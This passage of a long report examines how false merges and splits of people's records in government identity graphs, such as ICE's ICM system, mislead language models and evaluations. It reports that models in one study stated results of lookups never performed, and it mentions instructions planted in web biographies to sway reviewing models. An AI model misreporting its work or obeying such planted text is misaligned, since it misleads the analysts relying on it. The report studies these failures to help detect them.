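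It is not clear that this happened to Williams. She also observed immigration agents from a friend's car on another occasion, and redactions hide what J.C. recorded about her. The owner and the driver are easy to confuse even in a careful retelling. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) describes the agent looking up the license plate of the plaintiff who photographed the arrest and then calling that person's spouse, but the complaint makes clear that the plate belonged to the spouse.

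### A database or a search

The government denies the central allegation. A DHS spokesperson called the claim "meritless" and said the lawsuit rests on a "lie" that the department runs a database of domestic terrorists, according to McKay's summary of a *Wired* report. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the incidents were isolated, that DHS policy prohibits them, and that they did not amount to unconstitutional retaliation.

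The judge, John Woodcock, refused the plaintiffs' first request for emergency protection in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* reports that he found no evidence at that point that a database of protesters existed or that DHS had entered the plaintiffs' information in one. ICE officials had disavowed the agents' conduct and said they were considering discipline.

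The plaintiffs have since cited more evidence. They say that J.C. created records on six people in ICM, while the government counts eight. J.C. allegedly tagged two of those people as "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor". The plaintiffs also say that a witness testifying on behalf of DHS accepted that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents broke policy. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists the plaintiffs' reply brief on 16 October 2026, and the judge had not ruled on their new request by then.

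Part of the dispute is about what counts as a database. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE denies having a protester database* that ICE's departing head told Congress the agency collects data on people it suspects of potentially unlawful activity, which could include protesters. DHS could truthfully deny keeping a separate list of protesters even if its general case system contained records about them.

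The distinction matters little once records are in a searchable graph. Anyone with access could search for every person tagged "Professional Protestor" and get a list in seconds, although nobody had set out to compile one. A language model that writes database queries would make this easier, because the user would not need to know that the tag existed.

Palantir built ICM, but it is not a defendant, and the plaintiffs have not accused it of creating these records. According to McKay, Palantir's government contracts to maintain and expand the system have totaled nearly $126 million since 2022, including $30 million for a newer product called ImmigrationOS. Palantir's general position is that it supplies software and its customers control the data in it.

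### Faces and license plates as evidence of identity

The complaint also describes how agents identify strangers on the street. It relies partly on government records and partly on press reports, so some of its details are better supported than others.

The Mobile Fortify app lets an agent photograph a face and search about 200 million images in government databases. If it finds a possible match, it displays that person's name and biographical details. Agents had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026. The government keeps each photograph, and a record of where the agent took it, for 15 years in the Automated Targeting System, which it uses to screen travellers.

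A face search is a form of record linkage, and a large collection of images causes the same problem as a long watchlist. Even if the software wrongly matched one pair of images in 100 million, each search would return two wrong matches on average. The complaint gives no error rate for Mobile Fortify and does not establish whether agents see how strong a match is. If a wrong match entered the targeting system, the name, photograph and location would arrive together and look like a well-documented sighting.

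Agents look up license plates with an app called Mobile Companion. According to the complaint, it returns a car's past sightings and travel patterns, along with data from commercial brokers that can include telephone numbers, addresses and associates. Agents can also set it to alert them when a camera detects a particular plate. Because all of this data is linked to the car, the movements of two spouses who share one look like one person's, and each spouse may be wrongly linked to the other's associates.

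A mistaken link between two people's records would be hard for either of them to correct. They would first have to learn that it existed, and a data broker could supply it again after an agency deleted it.

The plaintiffs also allege that a January 2026 DHS memo asked investigators in Minnesota to use "one consolidated form" to record images, license plates and identifications of protesters they had not arrested. An investigator who puts a photograph, a plate and a name on the same form is asserting that they belong to one person. The complaint does not describe any check on whether they do.

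### Where a language model enters

Language models played no part in Ibrahim's case or Ramirez's. In the Maine plaintiffs' account of the telephone call and the border stop, people also read the records and decided what to do. But the same agencies have begun to use language models for related work.

DHS's public inventory of its AI uses in 2025 includes a Palantir tool that helps ICE process tips from the public. Commercial language models summarise each tip and translate those written in other languages. This task is much narrower than answering questions over a fused graph, because the model works on the submitted tip. The summaries could still affect the graph later. For example, a tip might read "I think it was Yuri Melnik, but I only saw him from behind", and its summary "Yuri Melnik seen at warehouse". An investigator who saved that summary would record a doubtful identification as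 a firm one.

Palantir also sells software called AIP that connects language models to an organisation's data. Its documentation describes a tool that lets a model filter and count objects, such as people or vehicles, and follow the links between them. Whoever sets up the tool chooses which types of object the model can access and which properties it can read.

Each customer decides whether a model sees match scores and provenance. For a model to see them, the agency would have to store them as properties and give the model access. The documentation describes what the product can do, but it does not establish that ICE has connected a language model to ICM or what such a model would be allowed to see.

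In Ibrahim's case, it was easy to separate what each part of the system did. Kelley ticked the wrong boxes, the computers copied his choices, and the airline acted on them. To investigate an error in a system that includes a language model, an investigator would also need the graph as it stood on the day, the text that the software retrieved from it, and the model's answer. A finding that an agency had used AI, or that a record was out of date, would not by itself show whether the model repeated a false record, the model misread a correct one, or an analyst ignored a warning in the answer.

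## What model evaluations can and cannot reveal about wrong links

Agencies usually test a language model's answers to find out whether they can rely on it. Most of these tests are model-level evaluations, which assume the data is correct. The Melnik node wrongly merges the man at the airport with the arms broker, so the model answers that the man at the airport is connected to Oleg Tarasenko and Anna Brandt, although only the arms broker knows Tarasenko. Whether a test marks that answer wrong depends on what the test compares it with.

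### Answer keys

Most often, people test a model by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The easiest way to produce the answer key is to query the graph and store the result. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) made their key this way in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, which suited their purpose of finding out whether automatic checks catch a model's mistakes in querying a graph.

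On the agency's graph, the query for Melnik's associates returns Tarasenko and Brandt, so the answer key lists both. A model that repeats the false merge gets full marks, while one that leaves out Tarasenko because the police report gives only an initial and a birth year loses marks. If the agency later separated the two men and ran the old test again, the model's score would fall because the key would still list Tarasenko.

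Public benchmarks also have ordinary errors in their answer keys. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inspected over 1,000 questions from 16 datasets for question answering over graphs. Two annotators reviewed each question and settled disagreements by discussion. They report that only 57 percent were factually correct on average, although the figures in their table average closer to 56. The rates ranged from 20 percent for a dataset about films to 99 percent for one of trivia questions. The rate was 52 percent for WebQSP, which several of the experiments on damaged graphs used.

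Some answer keys were plainly wrong. One gave "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others listed only one of many valid answers, or were out of date. One question was about what George Wilson does for a living, but didn't specify which of several people and fictional characters with that name was meant.

The 57 percent does not mean that 43 percent of the facts in the underlying graphs were false, because many answers were true when they were written. Freebase, the database behind several of the sets, stopped updating in 2016. But the outdated answers show how a test can miss an error that appears in both the graph and the answer key. WebQSP gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru, so it marks a model correct for reading his name from the old graph and wrong for naming his successor.

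Zhang and colleagues built a replacement set in which a language model writes each question together with a database query. Software keeps the question only if the query returns the expected answer from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. It kept 10,787 of 15,451 questions, and 96 percent of the 300 checked by hand were correct. This method removes careless errors in the answer key, but they acknowledge that it depends on the accuracy of the graph. On a graph containing the Melnik merge, the same check would confirm Tarasenko as a correct answer.

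GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54 to 85 percent when it was given exactly the facts it needed for each question. This suggests that better retrieval would help a lot. But false facts would have raised the score just as much if the answer key had contained them too.

### Faithful answers to false records

Faithfulness tests don't need an answer key. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factual errors, in which an answer departs from verifiable facts, from faithfulness errors, in which it contradicts, ignores or adds to the supplied material. A second language model, called the judge, usually scores the answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the judge rates how much of an answer's information is faithful to the available context, from none to all, but not whether the context is true. The merged record lists Tarasenko as Melnik's associate, so the judge should give the false answer the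 top score.

Models are good at staying faithful to the facts they are given, even when those facts are wrong. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn small sets of graph facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. They kept some sets true, made others false by swapping in different people, places or dates, and filled a third group with invented entities. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge gave an average of 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for false ones.

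Like a false merge, a swap of this kind gives one subject a fact that belongs to another, but the researchers chose the replacements at random. The invented entities can also partly stand in for private people whom a model has never encountered. But the models only had to restate the facts, so the experiment does not show how they would answer an analyst's question about those facts.

A model can lose marks for correcting a false fact. Llama 4 Scout received a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the true one, 1620, which counted as an error under the rules of the test.

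*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) asks each question twice, once with material that contains the answer and once with material that does not, and checks whether the model switches from answering to abstaining. Across 39 models, most of the errors came from answering when the material was insufficient. This test is relevant to false splits. If the model receives only the merged node and is asked how many companies the broker runs, it should say that the retrieved records do not show any, rather than that the broker runs none. The test does not help in the same way with a false merge, because the merged record does contain an answer and the model passes by giving it.

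### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Measuring this requires an answer key. If the key comes from the graph, the test measures how well the model's confidence predicts what the graph contains.

Even when the answer key is correct, a model can be well calibrated without identifying any wrong links, because calibration is measured across many answers. Suppose 5 percent of the nodes with the same text as Melnik's are false merges. A model that is 95 percent confident that each node is one man is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't identify which nodes are false merges. Its confidence is still worth reporting, because an analyst who sees "95 percent" can expect about one such node in twenty to be a false merge.

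High confidence can also come from the same evidence that caused a false link. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, gave two Claude models 372 pairs of author records with the same surname and first initial and at least two shared co-authors. Both models judged seven pairs to be the same person with a confidence of at least 0.8. One of the seven was a false match between Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who had worked with the same laboratory group. The other six make 86 percent correct, which fits the stated confidence, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be between 42 and nearly 100 percent. The second model's agreement added little assurance in the Kim case because the shared co-authors led both models to the same error.

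### Contradictory evidence

Suppose the police report had given the broker's full date of birth as 3 May 1984, and the merged node had kept it beside the engineer's, 12 March 1984. The answer "he was born on 12 March 1984" would then have one record supporting it and one contradicting it. Many existing measures would still give it a full score, because they require only one supporting document.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim against each document separately. Its main score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict, so a lower score is better. A claim that acknowledges both sides counts as supported by the documents on both sides.

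Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 reports each from conflicting documents, such as articles on contested questions. Between 50 and 56 percent of the claims took one side of a conflict. Telling the models to hedge, even with detailed rules, changed no model's score by more than two points. Liu and colleagues warn that their measure may be too harsh on some balanced reports, because a sentence such as "one source gives March and another gives May" can be split into two claims, each of which appears one-sided.

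The measure also depends on a language model to detect the conflicts. In a separate test on five existing datasets, the model detected 90 percent of the conflicts overall. Its lowest rate was 84 percent, on AmbigDocs, which covers different people, places and things that share a name.

An answer such as "Sources disagree about his date of birth" would score well for acknowledging the conflict, but it still treats the two Melniks as one man. A test of wrong links also has to give credit for recognizing that both dates may be correct and belong to different people.

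### Human review

People who review a model's answers can make the same mistake as an automatic judge if they see the same material. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied models that look things up in simulated calendars, weather services, shops and medical records. Three people labelled 100 answers as right or wrong and agreed unanimously on 91.

Gurram then wrote a program that recomputed the correct results from the simulators. Of the 85 answers it could check, its verdict differed from the reviewers' majority on 18. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the reviewers in none, and two were unclear. The reviewers' agreement showed only that they were consistent, since they had misjudged the same answers. They had worked from reference notes such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which described the task but gave no temperature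 to check.

Reviewers who see only the merged Melnik node would probably agree that Tarasenko is his associate. To check the link, they would need the police report, which gives only a single initial, or a way to ask the pump maker about its engineer.

### When a faulty test hides the damage

Gurram's main experiment shows how much a poor test can miss. After a model had chosen its first lookup, Gurram replaced one detail of the lookup with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier. The model then received a real record for the wrong person, which is close to what happens after a false merge. Gurram paired each run with another that used the same model and task but left the lookup unchanged.

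| How the answers were marked | Rise in wrong answers after the swap |
|---|---|
| Program that recomputes the correct result | 22.0 points |
| Three language model judges using the reference notes | 2.5 points |
| Simple text comparison with the notes | −3.2 points |

Giving a model the wrong patient's record raised its true error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 percent across 1,085 pairs. Where the altered lookup ran without a technical error, the rate rose by 44.7 points. An agency relying on the text comparison would have concluded that the wrong record slightly improved the model's answers.

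Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that a marker marks wrong, and *c* the share of right answers that it marks right. If damage to the data raises the true error rate by *d*, the measured rise is *d* × (*s* + *c* − 1), provided that the marker is equally reliable with and without the damage. A marker that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of answer reduces a 20-point rise to 16 points, and one that guesses at random reduces it to zero. On the same assumption, *s* + *c* − 1 was only about 0.11 for the three judges in Gurram's experiment.

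The choice of judge can also exaggerate an effect. When Kochelka and colleagues scored the same sentences with a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the gap between true and false facts was 0.18 points instead of 0.05, which would have suggested that the models resisted false facts much more than they did. The judges did not reliably identify which facts were false when the researchers asked them.

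Flaws in the test data can also make an evaluation misleading. When Liu and colleagues examined 50 of their conflict detector's apparent errors, they attributed 28 to the datasets' labels. Gopal and colleagues rebuilt their test of names across scripts because some items in the first version paired two different aliases of one person instead of two spellings of one alias. Wikidata keeps a separate list of aliases for each language, and the software had picked from each list independently. A model could therefore fail an item because the name was different, and the researchers would have attributed the failure to the script.

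An evaluation's scoring rule can also encourage models to guess when a link is doubtful. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), which tests how errors spread between cooperating models, instructs its judge to mark abstention as incorrect. Under that rule, a model that answers "these records may describe two men" scores no higher than one that names the wrong man, so guessing is always the better strategy. A fairer rule would give one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer. Answering would then raise the expected score only if the model's confidence was above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 95 percent for a penalty of 19.

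### Which test could catch which error

Different kinds of errors in a fused graph leave different traces, so a test that detects one kind can miss another. An uncleared old hit is a past match that officials ruled out, but the clearance was never recorded in the graph.

| Evaluation | False merge with contradictory fields | False merge without them | False split | Uncleared old hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
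| Key drawn from the graph | No: the key contains the merge | No: the key contains the merge | No: the key lacks the same facts | No: the key lacks the clearance |
| Key from outside the graph | Yes, for people the key covers | Yes, for people the key covers | Yes, for people the key covers | Yes, if the key records the clearance |
| Faithfulness | Rarely: either value agrees with a record | No: the answer agrees with the record | Only an overclaim, such as "none" for "none found" | Only an overclaim, such as "match" for "possible match" |
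| Calibration, with a true key | Partly: confidence should drop on these nodes | Only the average rate, not the node | Only the average rate, not the node | Partly: a visibly blank outcome should lower confidence |
| Contradictory evidence | Yes, if the model receives both values | No: nothing conflicts | Only if the model receives both nodes and they conflict | No: the clearance is missing |
| Human review | Yes, if reviewers see both values | Only with source records or outside facts | Only if reviewers search for other records | Only if reviewers ask for the outcome |

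An answer key from outside the graph is the only entry that works in every column. It also takes the most work to make, because somebody has to establish who each person is without relying on the system under test.

The second column is the hardest because when the merged text could equally describe one man, no test of the model's reasoning can get it to detect that there are two. A model that reviewed its own merges with the merge-by-default prompt that Smith and colleagues used on sanctions records would probably approve every merge in this column.

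Formal rules about the graph have the same limitation. Orzechowski and colleagues tested checks based on an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things a graph contains and how they can relate. A rule that each person has one date of birth would flag the node with birth dates in March and May. No such rule would flag Tarasenko, because he is a person and people can have associates.

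### What model tests are still good for

Model tests are still well worth running. Testers can find out whether a model reports a contradiction by writing a record with two dates of birth and checking whether the answer mentions both. They don't need to know who the two Melniks are. Such tests take little enough work to repeat whenever the agency changes its model, instructions or retrieval software.

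Evaluations can also distinguish a model that cannot use evidence from one that never received it. *When Names Cross Scripts* includes five pairs of different historical people whose names are written identically. Five models judged each pair. With only the names, they got none of the 25 decisions right. With descriptions drawn from historical sources, they got 24 right and abstained on the other. This is a reason for agencies to give models source records along with names.

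In the same study, one small model, Qwen3-8B, correctly distinguished ten pairs of people when given only the descriptions, then merged them when the researchers put the names back. A test like this could show an agency that its model gives too much weight to a matching name.

Model tests can also expose faults that have nothing to do with the records or the links between them. In Gurram's study, models reported results from lookups that were never done, and the rate reached 42.5 percent of runs for one model. This happened largely because the software around the model accepted a lookup request and a final answer in the same message and ended the run without doing the lookup. An agency choosing between two models with the same accuracy should prefer the one that reports doubt when the records justify it, since some links will always be wrong.

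A model that scores well on these tests will probably report a contradiction if its input contains one. The earlier merging, summarising and retrieval steps determine whether the contradiction reaches the input.

### A test with planted errors

A system-level evaluation could measure how often wrong links affect the model's answers. The testers would need to know the identities of the people in the test from a source outside the graph. Fingerprints could supply that knowledge, as they did for the Texas criminal justice records, or the testers could invent a population and write all its records themselves.

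1. Choose pairs of different people whom the matching software nearly linked. Random pairs would be too easy, since they rarely have anything in common.
2. Make two copies of the source data. In one, force a false link between the two people, or break a true link so that one person becomes two nodes. Leave the other copy untouched.
3. Run the agency's usual software on both copies, including the steps that merge, summarise and retrieve.
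4. Put the same questions to the model on each copy, several times, because its answers may vary between runs.
5. Compare every answer with what the testers know to be true.

Sui and colleagues already test the same questions on an intact and a damaged graph, and Gurram pairs each damaged run with a clean one. This design also makes the damage look like a real linkage error.

The testers take three measurements. The detection rate is the share of planted errors for which the answer includes a warning that a record may combine two people or leave out some of one person's data. The false alarm rate is the share of untouched cases that draw the same warning. The third measurement is the number of changed answers, meaning pairs in which the model was right on one copy and wrong on the other.

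The untouched cases should include real people whose correct records look like linkage errors. Otherwise, a model could score well by flagging every unusual record. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) describes a good example of this approach, a test of whether an agent could tell faulty checks from unusual data. The researchers planted faults in nine batches of files and left 15 others alone, some of which had statistics resembling those of the faulty batches. In an intelligence graph, the equivalent would be an engineer who also deals in arms and keeps his two circles of contacts apart, so that his record looks like two people's records merged by mistake.

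The planted merges should also include some with no contradictory fields. The model should warn about these no more often than about comparable untouched cases. If it warns more often, the testers have probably left a trace of their own, such as an odd file date, and need to fix the test before trusting its other results.

If a model warns about 60 percent of planted merges and 5 percent of untouched nodes, 92 percent of its warnings are right in a test with equal numbers of each. In a graph where 1 percent of nodes are false merges, only 11 percent of its warnings would be right, so the agency has to recalculate this figure for its own base rate. A test with 200 planted merges also leaves a margin of error of about 7 points on a detection rate near 50 percent.

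Warnings can also spoil correct answers. Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts in the models' evidence and let them answer again. Among the questions with detected conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and spoiled 5 of its 171 right ones. At the same rates, if only 100 of 10,000 answers had been wrong at first, it would have corrected 74 and spoiled about 290.

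Planted errors may still differ from real ones in unexpected ways. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore tried their checks on real mistakes as well as artificial ones. On a protein database, warnings based on an expert-written ontology were only marginally more precise than random warnings when applied to a model's real answers. A planted-error test needs a similar comparison, which requires some real false merges.

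### Auditing the links themselves

Auditors can check links without using the language model by drawing nodes at random, reading the source records, and deciding whether each node represents one person. They should not see the match scores, and they should use outside evidence where they can get it.

The number of nodes they need depends on the error rate *p* they expect and the margin *e* they will accept. At 95 percent confidence, the standard formula is

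*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Estimating an error rate of about 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes a sample of about 1,520 nodes (*n* = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005²). The required sample size is almost the same for a graph of a million nodes as for one of a hundred million. If the true rate were 5 percent, this sample would give a margin of about 1.1 points, and a margin of half a point would take about 7,300 nodes.

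With a 1 percent error rate, the auditors would find about 15 false merges, enough to estimate the real error rate but too few to evaluate a model. If the model warned about 5 of the 15, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 percent. The planted-error test complements the audit by providing enough errors to measure the model's response.

When false merges are rare, the auditors' own mistakes matter more. If they wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound nodes as false merges, they would add about 15 nodes to the 15 real false merges and report about twice the true rate. A second auditor should independently check every node the first one flags.

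False splits are harder to audit because the evidence lies outside the sampled node. Auditors must search the rest of the graph for other records of the same person. A search that relies on the original blocking rules would miss the warehouse firm that the typing error put in 1948, so the count of splits is likely to be too low. A person in two nodes also has two chances of being sampled, so to estimate the share of people affected, auditors have to give each of that person's nodes half the weight.

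A random sample of all nodes contains few of the people analysts ask about most. An agency that wants a separate estimate for watchlisted people, at the same precision and expected error rate, needs about 1,520 nodes from that group alone. By comparison, the 2007 audit checked 105 watchlist records.

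## Tests of ways to find and undo wrong links

Wrong links are easiest to find before the software merges the records, because merging and summarising can remove the contradictions that would reveal them. *How LLMs are changing screening* (May 2026) describes how OpenSanctions, which supplied the sanctions benchmark, now uses two language models to review proposed matches at this stage.

### Two models and a person

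Name-matching software first proposes a pair of records that agree on enough fields, such as names and dates. One language model acts as an analyst and decides whether they match. Another acts as a senior reviewer and looks for reasons to doubt that decision. If the models disagree, a person reviews the pair.

The models also get written instructions for each type of list. The instructions for terrorist groups warn against merging the Real IRA, the Provisional IRA and the Continuity IRA.

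In one of two examples OpenSanctions gives, two records of a Chinese politician had matching names in Chinese characters, the same birth month and the same ethnicity, and the analyst model proposed a merge. The reviewer model flagged the merge because one record placed him in Ningxia's delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in Gansu's. The pair went to a person, but OpenSanctions does not report the outcome. The different delegations are a good reason for doubt, though the two records may still describe one man.

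The other example was a pair of Austrian records for substitute members of the municipal councils of Schlins and Schruns. The records' titles differ by two letters, and the pair had a similarity score of 0.97. The review correctly kept them apart because Schlins and Schruns are different villages.

The models also make mistakes. OpenSanctions has seen them have trouble recognising that a defence minister can later become prime minister, because "they're very different jobs". That would be a serious weakness in intelligence work, where the same person may broker arms and run a warehouse firm.

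OpenSanctions, describing its own system, reports that its database now has fewer split records because the models review plausible duplicates that its staff never had time to check. It gives no error rates and does not report how many false merges the models have let through.

Both examples also depended on descriptive text, such as biographies and job titles. A police report with only an initial and a birth year has almost no details that could show a reviewer that a link is wrong. Longer notes would help, but OpenSanctions warns that internal notes often contain opinions that could bias a model. Someone could also plant instructions to the model in a biography on a government website.

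### When both models make the same mistake

A second model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. On the sanctions benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 3.9 percent of non-matching pairs. If two models each had that error rate and their errors were independent, only about 0.15 percent of non-matching pairs would be accepted by both. If they always made the same errors, the figure would stay at 3.9 percent.

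Some evidence suggests that models share weaknesses, such as the trouble with names in different scripts that Smith and colleagues found. If both models reject a true match because they fail to recognise a name in Cyrillic, their answers agree, so no person reviews the pair.

The rule-based matcher has the opposite weakness, since it merges too readily. That is a good reason to have language models review its proposals.

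An agency can measure shared errors by having people check a random sample of the pairs on which both models agreed. Checking only the pairs on which the models disagreed would miss these errors. If reviewers check 300 pairs that both models accepted and find no false merges, the rate of false merges among such pairs is probably below 1 percent.

### Checking facts does not check identities

Once the software has merged two people's records, a model could look for errors in the graph. Most research on this is about whether individual facts are true. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested an automatic fact checker on 7,479 facts from Wikipedia about 500 subjects. The checker confirmed nearly all of them and almost never accepted false statements.

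Such a checker could confirm every fact on the merged Melnik node, because each fact has a source and is true of one of the two men.

Facts without a source are also unreliable evidence of an error. *FactNet* (2026) describes an audit of 300 facts that software had failed to find in the relevant source page. The text did contain the fact in 24 percent of cases. For dates, including dates of birth, the figure was 38 percent, mostly because the text worded the date differently.

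Models may also respond poorly to false statements in a prompt. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave models 2,685 false and 895 true statements in five languages, all made from multiple-choice exam questions. It concludes that models respond to factual errors "ambiguously and ineffectively".

*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for faulty database queries, not faulty data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the problem in 64 of 75 defective queries (85 percent) but also flagged 5 of 15 correct queries as defective. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47 percent of the correct queries, and o3-mini flagged none. Because the test included only 15 correct queries, a model that flagged none could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 20 percent.

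Older methods look for relationships that don't fit the rest of the graph. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes one that judges a relationship partly by the other paths between the same two entities. This method could make a false merge look more reliable, since both the police report and the watchlist entry connect the merged Melnik to Tarasenko. According to the survey, detection is hard to test because researchers have few confirmed examples of errors, even though about 26 percent of the facts in NELL, an automatically built graph, are wrong.

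Language models can repair some kinds of error. In *Entity Quality Enhancement in Knowledge Graphs through LLM-based Question Answering*, Kamaladdini Ezzabady and Benamara (2025) had a model revise entities in extracted facts by answering multiple-choice questions, which improved results on two datasets. But they studied entities without proper names, so the result does not cover people.

None of these studies tested whether a model can detect that two people have been merged into one node, so their detection rates may not apply to that task.

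### When repairs make the graph worse

A model that repairs a graph can split real people as well as separate merged ones. Let *b* be the share of nodes that are false merges, *d* the share of those that the model detects, and *f* the share of sound nodes that it wrongly flags. If software splits every flagged node, it repairs *b* × *d* of the nodes and damages (1 − *b*) × *f* of them. The number of wrong nodes falls only if

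*f* < *d* × *b* / (1 − *b*)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 nodes are false merges, and the model detects 85 of them. For most of its splits to be correct, it must wrongly split fewer than 85 of the 9,900 sound nodes, a false-alarm rate below 0.86 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model meets this standard, testers would need to run it on about 350 sound nodes and see no false alarms.

If the model wrongly flagged a third of the sound nodes, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with correct queries, it would split 3,300 real people to repair 85 false merges. Having a person check every flag would prevent most of the damage, but at ten minutes per node it would take about 560 hours. (This calculation treats a false split and a false merge as equally harmful, and assumes that each repair puts every record back with the right person.)

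A model does not need to be this accurate if it only flags links as doubtful. The software can then keep each flagged link, show users that it is doubtful, and put the most important cases first in the review queue.

### Keeping doubt in the graph

An agency can keep that doubt visible by storing every record as its own node and connecting likely matches with scored "possibly the same" links. Zheng and colleagues' synonym links are similar but have no scores.

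For the two Melniks, the graph would contain five records and three links. The probabilities in this table are invented, but an agency could estimate them by auditing past links with similar scores.

| Link | What agrees | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| R1–R2, visa application and border crossing | Full name, birth year, passport number | 99% |
| R3–R4, police report and watchlist entry | Surname, initial, birth year, associate | 90% |
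| R1–R3, visa application and police report | Surname, initial, birth year, city | 30% |

When the engineer lands, the analyst asks who he is connected to. The software starts from his passport number and runs the query twice. It finds only Anna Brandt without the doubtful R1–R3 link, and also finds Tarasenko when the link is included. It gives the model both results and the records behind them.

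The model can then answer that the man travelled with Brandt. It can add that there is about a 30 percent chance he is the "Y. Melnik" in a police report, in which case he may also know Tarasenko. He is the man on the watchlist only if the R1–R3 and R3–R4 links are both right. If those links are independent, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. The analyst now knows that the next step is to find out who was in the car with Tarasenko.

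This design can't help with the warehouse firm, because blocking left the graph with no doubtful link to show.

Answering under every possible grouping of the records quickly becomes impractical, because five records can be grouped into people in 52 ways and ten records in 115,975. The software can instead draw 1,000 random versions of the graph, including each link as often as its probability suggests, and count how many contain the connection. If 30 percent of them do, the margin of error from sampling is about 3 percentage points. Each version must also be consistent, so if R1 matches R3 and R3 matches R4, it must treat R1 and R4 as the same man.

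Keeping records separate makes retrieval slower. If people have five records each on average, a search that would have read 1,000 merged nodes has to read about 5,000 records and repeat some of the work for each version of the graph. The answers are also longer, and analysts may skip the warnings if every answer has several. Software can limit this by showing warnings only for doubtful links that would change the answer.

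### Whether models use the scores

Showing a model a match score helps only if the model interprets it correctly. A model could easily read a score like the 0.97 for the Schlins and Schruns records as near certainty. It would be safer to show the share of links with similar scores that were correct when people checked them.

The experiments on damaged graphs did not vary match scores, so they don't show how models would use those scores. An agency could test its own model by giving it identical records and changing only the stated chance that a link is right, for example from 10 to 50 to 95 percent. The confidence expressed in the answer should rise with the number. The agency should also test the same records without a number to find out whether the model was relying on the score or on the matching name.

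Instructions alone may not be enough, since telling models to hedge made almost no difference in Liu and colleagues' tests. Running the query twice is safer because the model doesn't have to identify what depends on the doubtful link, though it still has to report both results.

### Undoing a merge

A merge is reversible if the system keeps the original records and stores the merge as a separate decision, with its date, its evidence and who or what made it. OpenSanctions does part of this. According to Smith and colleagues, it logs each analyst's judgment and can revisit that judgment when new evidence arrives. Withdrawing a merge is easier than correcting its effects, because the error may already have spread well beyond the node.

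| What the false merge affected | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| The node's fields and relationships | Rebuild both people from their source records |
| Later merges based on the combined contacts | Score those pairs again using each man's own contacts |
| Related records that the software merged automatically | Separate them as well |
| Summaries of the node and the surrounding graph | Write new ones from the separated records |
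| Search indexes and cached answers | Delete and rebuild them |
| Reports already sent and copies in other databases | Find the recipients and send them a correction |

Some damage may be permanent. Suppose an analyst typed "speaks Turkish" directly into the merged Melnik node without giving a source. After the split, nobody can tell which man the note describes. An agency can prevent this by requiring every new fact to be attached to a source record instead of a merged node.

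The matching software may also repeat the merge the next night, because the two records still look alike. The agency therefore has to store its finding that they describe different men. It also has to find any reports that were based on the false answer and have since been added to the graph as sources. A report that "Melnik, an engineer, knows Tarasenko" would look like new evidence for merging the two records again.

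To recall an answer, the agency needs a log of the records and links behind it, the text the model received, and the people who read the answer. When the agency withdraws the R1–R3 link, the software can list every answer that relied on that link. This would make it practical to find every copy of an error, as the court ordered in Rahinah Ibrahim's case.

False splits are harder to correct this way. If the agency later connects the warehouse firm to the broker, it can't use the log to find the affected answers, because no earlier answer used the missing link. The software has to find old questions about the broker and run them again.

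### Coloured links in European border systems

The European Union is building a multiple-identity detector that marks links between records by certainty and sends doubtful ones to people for review. *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2019) established the system, which will connect records across six EU databases covering borders, visas, asylum, police alerts and criminal records.

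The detector is not yet in use. A note from the Council of the EU (2025) scheduled its launch for after 2026. eu-LISA, the agency building it, planned to launch the links to the police alert database in 2027, although governments have since considered a revised roadmap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1156* (2026) set 12 June 2026 as the start date for the repository of identity data that supports the detector. That month, Biometric Update (2026) reported that eu-LISA was still working to connect the asylum database to the detector.

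The law's *CHAPTER V Multiple-identity detector* defines four colours:

| Colour | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| White | The records belong to the same person | Software, or an official after a check |
| Yellow | The records conflict, and nobody has checked them yet | Software |
| Green | The records belong to different people | An official |
| Red | Someone is using an identity or travel document unlawfully | An official |

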